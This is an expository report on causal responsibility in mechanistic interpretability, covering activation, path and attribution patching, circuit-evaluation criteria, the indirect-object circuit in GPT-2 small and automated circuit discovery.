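# Causal responsibility in mechanistic interpretability: what interventions on a neural network show about its circuits

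## Neural networks as causal graphs that can be intervened on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its internal numbers, called weights, and nobody writes down the method by which the finished network answers a question. Researchers try to recover that method, usually by changing something inside the network while it runs and observing the effect on its output. A recent overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), defines the field's aim as finding the components whose activations are "causally responsible for specific behaviors". Researchers disagree about what it takes to be causally responsible in this sense, though the dispute is mostly about what the measurements establish and seldom about the measurements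 themselves.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example. A language model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At the last position, it produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the model completes the prompt correctly, "Paris" has the highest logit.

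A layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. At the position of "is", a head computes a weight for each position up to and including its own, then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This is how information about "France" can reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP layers as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

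Neither kind of part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total at its position, the residual stream, and later parts take their input from that total. With h₀ for the stream at the start and hₗ for the stream after layer l, and leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, the computation is:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Substituting each line into the next shows that the final stream equals the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers added.

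Drawing an arrow from each part of the network to every later part that takes its output as input gives a directed graph without loops, which runs from the tokens to the logits. The graph is dense because the residual stream connects a head in an early layer to all the heads and MLP layers above it. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network. In this report, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, a subspace (a few chosen directions within a vector) or an edge between two parts. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input.

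### Structural causal models and the do-operation

The formal language for describing causes in such a graph comes from causal inference, above all from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a structural causal model, some variables get their values from outside the model, according to a probability distribution. Every other variable Vᵢ has a function that computes its value from its direct causes, which are the variables with arrows into it. The do-operation, do(Vᵢ = v), replaces the function for Vᵢ with the constant v and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

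Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations. Suppose that f₁ adds 1, f₂ doubles and f₃ subtracts 3. An input of 4 then gives H₁ = 5, H₂ = 10 and Y = 7. The intervention do(H₁ = 0) sets H₁ to 0 and runs the later functions on that value, so H₂ = 0 and Y = −3, while X stays at 4. Setting H₁ to 0 therefore differs from observing that it is 0, which would let us infer that the input was −1. Setting it reveals nothing about the input but does show what H₁ contributes to Y.

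A transformer differs from this toy only in size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, matches the parts of a network to those of a causal model. The outside variables are the inputs, drawn from some distribution of prompts; the internal variables are the activations and the output; the functions are the network's layers; and the causal graph is its computation graph. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an intervention on a network in the same way, as holding chosen neurons at chosen values during the run while the rest operate as usual. The distribution of prompts matters because it represents the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. For example, a head might have a large average effect on questions about capitals and none on arithmetic.

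A researcher can run the same sentence through the same neural network under any intervention. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, this avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that the same subject cannot be observed under two treatments at once. A medical trial, for example, can only compare groups of patients, because a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B at the same moment. The network contains no randomness once the input and the intervention are fixed, so the effect of an intervention on one prompt is the difference between two outputs. Statistical uncertainty enters only when someone averages over a sample of prompts or interventions and generalises from it.

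*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the size of a component's effect, which is a well-defined quantity with one correct value, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. A large effect does not establish that claim, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the same output.

A second difficulty is that a complete causal graph of a model may not explain its behavior. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a model's computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from its inputs to its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can list every operation that led to "Paris". Millière and Buckner had already argued, reasonably, that such a complete mathematical description would not explain what the model does in a particular case, because it would be a hopelessly complicated series of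 linear and nonlinear transformations. Researchers want a much smaller graph that a person can follow, and the competing accounts of causal responsibility differ over what justifies leaving out the rest.

### Patching, ablation and circuits on one prompt

In the running example, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To study this behaviour, a researcher needs a set of such prompts and a score. Each prompt, called the clean input, is paired with a corrupted input. Here the corrupted input is "The capital of Germany is", which has the same form but leads to "Berlin". The two inputs differ only in the country, so any difference between the two runs comes from that change.

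A common score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Berlin". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Because the residual stream is additive, the logit difference is also a sum of contributions from the starting vector and each component's own output, provided the final rescaling stays fixed. But removing a component also changes the inputs of everything after it, so its contribution to the sum does not give the effect of removing it. Measuring that effect requires intervening and letting the later layers recompute.

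Activation patching does this in three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the France prompt and stores all the activations, then runs it normally on the Germany prompt. The third run uses the Germany prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France run, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 5 on the France prompt and −6 on the Germany prompt, and that patching one attention head brings it to −1. The head's activation has then moved the score by 5 of the 11 points that separate the two runs. Researchers usually infer that this head carries information about the country and that the model uses it to choose an answer. They can also patch from the Germany run into the France run, which tests whether the change is enough to stop the model from answering "Paris".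 They usually repeat the experiment for every head and MLP layer, often at every position.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The last of these is the same operation as patching. Ablation is the older technique. Connectionists in the 1980s disabled units at random and found that their networks' performance declined gradually, much as a brain's does after damage. Later researchers disabled particular units to find out what they were for. Millière and Buckner explain that the results are hard to interpret because networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and to use one neuron for several unrelated concepts, so deleting a neuron affects much besides the behaviour under study.

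Both operations can also act on an edge. Path patching replaces what one component sends to another, without changing what the first component sends elsewhere.

A circuit is a subgraph, made up of components and the edges between them, that researchers propose carries out a behaviour. For the capital prompt, the proposed circuit might be an MLP layer that adds information about Paris at the position of "France" and a head that moves it to the last position. A real example is the induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. It continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B the model predicts C. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the first B. At the second B, another head uses that information to attend to C and raises the logit of C. The proposed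 circuit includes the connection between the two heads as well as the heads themselves. Soon afterwards, researchers described the best-known circuit in a pretrained language model, which works out which of two people receives something in a sentence.

### How the causal framing took hold

Interpretability began with inspecting weights rather than intervening on networks. Mueller and colleagues trace it back to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their account of backpropagation, the algorithm that still trains neural networks, and inspected the weights of their small networks one by one to see what rules they had learned. The early circuit work revived this approach on a larger scale. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles on image recognition that he and other researchers at OpenAI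 published between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier and which researchers increasingly distrusted. The group tried to explain neurons through their weights. When members of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, they compared their task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

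Researchers in natural language processing had meanwhile relied on probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Probing studies multiplied between about 2016 and 2019 and showed that activations contain a great deal of linguistic information, but they could not show that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably predict from the activations on the capital prompt that France is in Europe, but this would not show whether the continent plays any part in producing "Paris". Millière and Buckner offer the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond does not represent the word.

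A probe can even succeed on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and of 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish any layer from its random counterparts. Much of what the probes picked up was evidently available in the words themselves. The trained model's advantage over the random copies was larger in the later layers, so BERT may still compute something about sentiment, but the probes' accuracy was poor evidence that it does.

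The remedy was to change the activations and check whether the output changed. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations related to grammatical number, altered them, and improved the model's subject-verb agreement. In 2020 Vig and colleagues introduced a general framework based on causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin has in this example. Given "The nurse said that", their model assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept the original sentence, gave one component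 the activation it had on the altered sentence, and measured how far the prediction moved, which is the component's indirect effect. They found most of the indirect effect in a small part of the network.

That procedure is activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues with first applying it to neural networks, both in the same year. Many newcomers first encountered it in 2022, in a widely read study by Meng and colleagues of where a language model stores facts. Over the next two years, patching became the usual way to propose and check circuits. Conmy and colleagues automated it with a program that works backwards from the output and removes every edge that can be patched with little change in the score. Those studies used GPT-2 and similar models, which are far smaller than current ones. Researchers still use their experimental design, although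 the specific findings are now mainly of historical interest. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening.

### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Not everyone uses the word "mechanistic" so strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, in which mechanistic research discovers the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through a network's internal representations. Some researchers narrow it further and require a complete pathway, a standard that the original work on the induction circuit would not have met for a large model. A looser technical sense covers any inspection of a model's internals. In its cultural senses, the word can refer to the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about the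 dangers of AI, or, most broadly, to all of AI interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that, as of 2024, work under the label seldom mentioned causality. The causal framing therefore prevails more as a standard for judging claims than as a description of what everyone in the field does. For instance, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret, find those features by correlation, and researchers need a separate intervention to show that the model depends on them.

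Mueller and colleagues sort the literature by causal mediator, the kind of component that researchers treat as a node in the graph. Whole layers are few and easy to search, but hard to interpret. Neurons and heads are finer, but there may be too many to test, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Directions and subspaces can match a concept more closely, but researchers have to train an additional tool to find them, and what it finds may not be what the original model uses. Two patching studies of the capital prompt could therefore identify different causes, one a layer and the other a direction within it, and both be correct. Mueller and colleagues do not think that a list of influential mediators amounts to an understanding of the mechanism. They also ask that an explanation use as little of the graph as possible, hold over a wide range of inputs, account for the behaviour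 in question and little else, and remain faithful to the original model.

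## The view that a component is responsible if changing it changes the output

On the most modest account of causal responsibility, a component is responsible for a behaviour to the extent that changing its activation changes the model's output. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts the field's techniques for non-experts, poses the question as "Which internal components, if changed, would change the model's output?" The answer always depends on the pair of inputs, the replacement value and the score. A complete claim might be that replacing a certain head's activation on a prompt about Germany with its activation on a prompt about France raises the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" by 5. Anyone with the weights can check this claim without knowing what the head represents.

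Mueller and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would have happened if the second had, and would not have happened if the second had not. His test gives a yes-or-no answer. Researchers on neural networks usually want to know how large an effect is, and they take their definitions from later work in epidemiology and computer science.

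### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, split the effect of a change in input into the part that runs through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Let x* be the reference input, x the changed input, and Z(x) the activation that a component has on x. Let Y(x) be the score on x, and Y(x, z) the score on x when a researcher sets the component to z. Then:

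Total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

Direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

Indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

The total effect is the difference in output between ordinary runs on the old and new inputs. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the component at its old activation. For the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the old input and gives the component the activation it would have had on the new one. The term "direct" is slightly misleading, because the direct effect includes everything that travels through the network's other components.

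Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but need not in general. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient, who takes both, recovers.

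Vig and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction in GPT-2. For attention heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. The gap was much larger for neurons. In the small version of GPT-2, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce each other.

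Some of that gap may come from the score, which they based on the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". Two neurons that each add 1 to the logit difference each multiply this ratio by about 2.7. Their score subtracts 1 from this factor, so each neuron has an effect of 1.7 alone, but the two together have an effect of 6.4, even though neither influences what the other does. They tested the heads on different sentences, where the total effect was only 0.25. For changes that small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same result.

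### Activation patching and its normalised score

The three runs of activation patching measure a component's indirect effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use prompts about landmarks. Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean input and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, with the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" as the score. In an invented example, the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run scores −1, and the corrupted run with one component's clean activation patched in scores 2. Dividing the improvement by the gap between the first two runs gives the normalised effect, or recovery:

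(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

A recovery of 0% means that the patch made no difference, and 100% means that it fully restored the clean score. The recoveries of different components can add up to more than 100%. Several components can each recover 75%, for instance, if they pass the same information along one after another. A single recovery can also fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. A patched score of 4 would give 125%, and a score of −2 would give −25%. Asiaee cuts such values off at 0% and 100%, which allows statistical bounds on the average but hides patches that overshoot the clean score or lower the score.

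A patch can also score well because it damages the model. If the damage left the model with no preference between the two cities, the logit difference would rise from −1 to 0, a recovery of 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the logit or log-probability of each answer as well as the difference.

The choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the corrupted prompt names the Louvre instead, patching picks out components that handle the landmark. If it is an Italian translation of the same sentence, patching picks out components that register the language. If it is "The Colosseum is in the country of", patching isolates the choice between attributes of the same landmark. Nanda, in *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), describes a model as a very large number of circuits, many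 of them active on any given input. A well-matched pair of prompts leaves most of these circuits in the same state in both runs, so patching doesn't change them. A component that matters equally for both prompts will therefore show no effect, however important it is. The replacement value matters as well, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that such choices of method can change the results.

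### Restoring and corrupting are different experiments

The procedure above puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. They call the opposite, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, noising. Heimersheim and Nanda use an example of logic gates to show that the two measure different things.

Suppose two components, A and B, feed into either an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are 1, or an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one is. Both components are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The table gives the results of patching A alone, and the results for B are the same by symmetry.

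| Gate | Patch | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| AND | Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| OR | Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| OR | Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |

With an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still 0. With an OR gate, restoring either input is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other is still 1. A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore miss both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain similar structures. One head may depend on an earlier one, as in an AND gate, or a backup head may be able to replace another, as in an OR gate.

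This example also undermines a common interpretation of null results. *PatchLens* states that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the AND gate, A carries exactly the relevant information, but restoring it still leaves the output unchanged.

Researchers often call a component "sufficient" if restoring it brings the behaviour back and "necessary" if corrupting it makes the behaviour disappear. By these definitions, each input to the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and the reverse is true for the OR gate. Both labels apply only when the rest of the network is in the state that the particular run put it in. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising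 the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its stored activation comes from a clean run and already reflects the head's copying. Restoring the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour.

Epidemiologists had already met this asymmetry. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland, in 1992, defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect that always add up to the total effect. There is also a pure indirect effect, which *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) sets beside the total one. If x is the clean input and x* the corrupted one, they correspond to the two directions of patching:

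Pure indirect effect (restoring) = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

Total indirect effect (corrupting) = Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x*))

Pearl's indirect effect is the pure indirect effect. Subtracting it from the total indirect effect gives the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. For A, the interaction is 1 in the AND gate, −1 in the OR gate and 0 in any linear system. Measuring it requires patching in both directions.

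### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so a large effect doesn't show how the head's influence reaches the output. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and merely strengthens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching can distinguish a head's direct effect on a later component from its effect through other heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence, introduced the technique to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on chosen receivers. The researchers first run the model on the original input, but replace the sender's activation with one from a different input and freeze every other head at its original activation. They record what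 the receivers would have computed. They then run the original input again, insert the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference. Freezing the other heads blocks routes through them, but the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" path in this study may still run through an MLP layer.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream. Writing out its computation in full gives each path its own copy of the input:

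output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test the path through both layers, a researcher changes only x₃. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples it, and the input is 1. The output is 12, and setting x₃ to 0 lowers it to 6, so this path contributes 6. The other three contribute 3, 2 and 1. The contributions add up to 12 only because both functions are linear.

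Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, the heads that continue repeated sequences, in a small transformer with two attention layers. They kept the original input on the paths that matter under this account and substituted unrelated text on all the other paths into the induction heads. On a scale where 0% means treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means agreeing perfectly with the full model, the standard account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they added paths by which heads in the first layer pass on information about the token at their own position. The connections in the standard account were real, but much of what the induction heads do depended on other connections.

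### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which becomes expensive when a layer contains tens of thousands of neurons. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, popularised a shortcut based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. Backpropagation computes this rate for every component at once. If a is a component's current activation, δ is the change that patching would make to it, and M is the score, then:

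M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Researchers have since applied the same estimate to edges between components. Nanda recommended the method for exploring a model and generating hypotheses, and did not present it as a replacement for activation patching.

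The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose M(a) = a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is half the true effect. A second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, accounts for the change in the gradient. Here it adds 4, which makes the estimate exact.

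Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the curvature behind attribution patching's error in language models comes from the downstream network's response to the patch, rather than from the activation function at the patched neuron. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and correcting for local curvature alone made the estimates worse. Their own correction computes the second-order term for the whole downstream network, which requires one more backward pass. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one.

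The table shows some of their results. It gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
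| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot, and using five steps reduced the error. Factual recall is a more serious problem, because the estimates were poor to begin with and the correction barely helped. Such errors can change which components a proposed circuit includes. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

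Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, so the score works better for deciding which estimates to check than which to discard.

Another remedy is to measure a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the median error in a small sample can serve as the correction. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. They also applied corrections from one set of prompts to another,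 which cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

All these corrections are meant to bring the estimate closer to the result of activation patching, so they have the same limits. For example, if the score is A × B and both are 0 in the corrupted run, restoring A alone has no effect. The gradient correctly predicts this, so even an accurate estimate makes A look irrelevant, although the score depends on it.

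### What a patching result supports

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend drawing fairly narrow conclusions. If restoring a set of activations restores the behaviour, the set forms a cross-section of the circuit, which means it captures the relevant information at some stage on the way to the output. If corrupting a component breaks the behaviour, that component is part of the circuit. Either result concerns only the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, and may not hold for other kinds of prompt. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the smallest set that restores the behaviour. They suggest starting with large pieces such as the residual stream, moving to finer ones, and using path patching last. They also suggest trying several kinds of corrupted prompt and several scores.

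Even with these restrictions, patching can answer useful questions. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what four language models do when a comment or name in code contradicts what the code does. They wrote 45 sets of short Python functions, matched token by token, and patched the residual stream in both directions between consistent and contradictory versions. When the models predicted a function's output, the patches that mattered were at the altered words in early layers, at a few other tokens in the middle layers, and near the end of the prompt in late layers. These patches locate the information that influences which prediction the model makes. Abdelsalam and colleagues present the result as a way to narrow the search for later work, and do not claim to have found how the models resolve the conflict.

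Finding that procedure would require knowing how the parts work together, which a list of individual effects may not reveal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this limit when they define localisation as finding the parts that matter, whatever those parts compute. For example, two networks might each have four components, A, B, C and D, which are all 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The first network outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The second does the same with the pairs A and C, and B and D. In both networks, corrupting any single component in the clean run leaves the output at 1, because the other pair is intact. Restoring any single component in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, because neither pair is complete. Judged by these effects, no component is responsible for the output, and the two networks are indistinguishable.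 Restoring A and B together in the corrupted run would distinguish them, because it changes the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second's at 0.

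## The view that a circuit is responsible if it reproduces the behaviour alone

Intervening on one component at a time could not distinguish the two four-component networks, but restoring a pair could. This suggests attributing a behaviour to a group of components rather than to each member separately. On this account, a circuit is responsible for a behaviour if it can still produce the behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the network. A head can therefore belong to the responsible circuit even if intervening on that head alone has no effect.

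In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the name "circuit hypothesis" for the underlying conjecture that language models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks. Without the word "small", the hypothesis would be trivially true, because the whole network always reproduces its own behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

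*Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced path patching, also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference on a set of prompts, and let F(C) be the same average when the researcher ablates everything outside circuit C. The set C \ K is C without the components in K.

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

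Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

A circuit C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness rules out circuits that lack something the behaviour needs. Completeness rules out circuits that stop matching the model when components are knocked out. Minimality rules out components that contribute nothing.

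Suppose a model contains two separate chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and either chain is enough for a score of 4. C₁ alone scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful, but it is not complete. Removing all of C₁'s components from the circuit leaves it empty, with a score of 0, while removing them from the model leaves C₂ intact and the score at 4. The circuit containing both chains is complete. It is also minimal, but only because the definition lets the researcher remove other components before testing a given one. If the researcher first removes C₂, removing any component of C₁ lowers the score from 4 to 0. With C₂ in place, removing that component changes nothing, so a simpler test that removed only one component at a time would discard it.

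The criteria therefore conflict. The full model is perfectly faithful and complete but contains far too many components. Cutting it down tends to remove the backup components that completeness requires. Leaving out components that work against the right answer makes the circuit smaller and raises its score, but also makes it less faithful to the model.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

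Wang and colleagues ran this test on a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A model can do this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. The researchers proposed that GPT-2 small's heads carry out these steps.

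To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This average preserves information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. They then used path patching to work backwards from the logits.

The researchers began with each head's direct path to the logits at the last position. Patching three heads, which they called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads placed an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The researchers also calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, the name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, the "negative name movers", raised the logit difference because these heads lower the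 logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Where a head attends depends partly on its query, a vector computed at the position the head attends from, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that affected where the name movers attended. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so these heads normally suppress attention to the repeated subject, and the researchers named them S-inhibition heads. They carry information about both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

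The researchers traced the S-inhibition heads' inputs to heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads work with previous token heads, as in the induction circuit, and attend to the word after the first "John". The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that differed in the position signal. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect, so these earlier heads mainly supply the position.

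Finally, the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over their function. The researchers added these to the circuit, which then had 26 heads: the three name movers and their eight backups, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads and nine heads in the earlier classes. The circuit uses each head only at certain positions, and these uses make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

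The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it recovered 87% of the model's score. Testing completeness in full was impractical, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them. In the minimality test, each component changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for a suitable choice of K, though several changed it by little more than that.

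The researchers also scored a cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would favour the cruder circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running when they tested the circuit. The model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, so the 26 heads depend on those layers to reproduce the behaviour. The researchers also reported that they did not understand how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John", and that they had not finished checking the duplicate token and induction heads.

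### Automated discovery

Finding this circuit took many experiments and a good deal of judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching part of the work with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which they presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the algorithm roughly as follows:

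1. Represent the model as a graph of components and edges, and start at the output.
2. Take an edge and replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted input.
3. Measure the change in the output, usually with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
4. Delete the edge permanently if the change is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise keep it.
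5. Continue backwards through the graph until no edges remain to test.

ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place. Suppose two edges feed an OR gate. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other can still activate the gate, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour, but which edge it contains depends on the order of testing. Testing each edge separately in the intact model could miss both, as in the earlier example.

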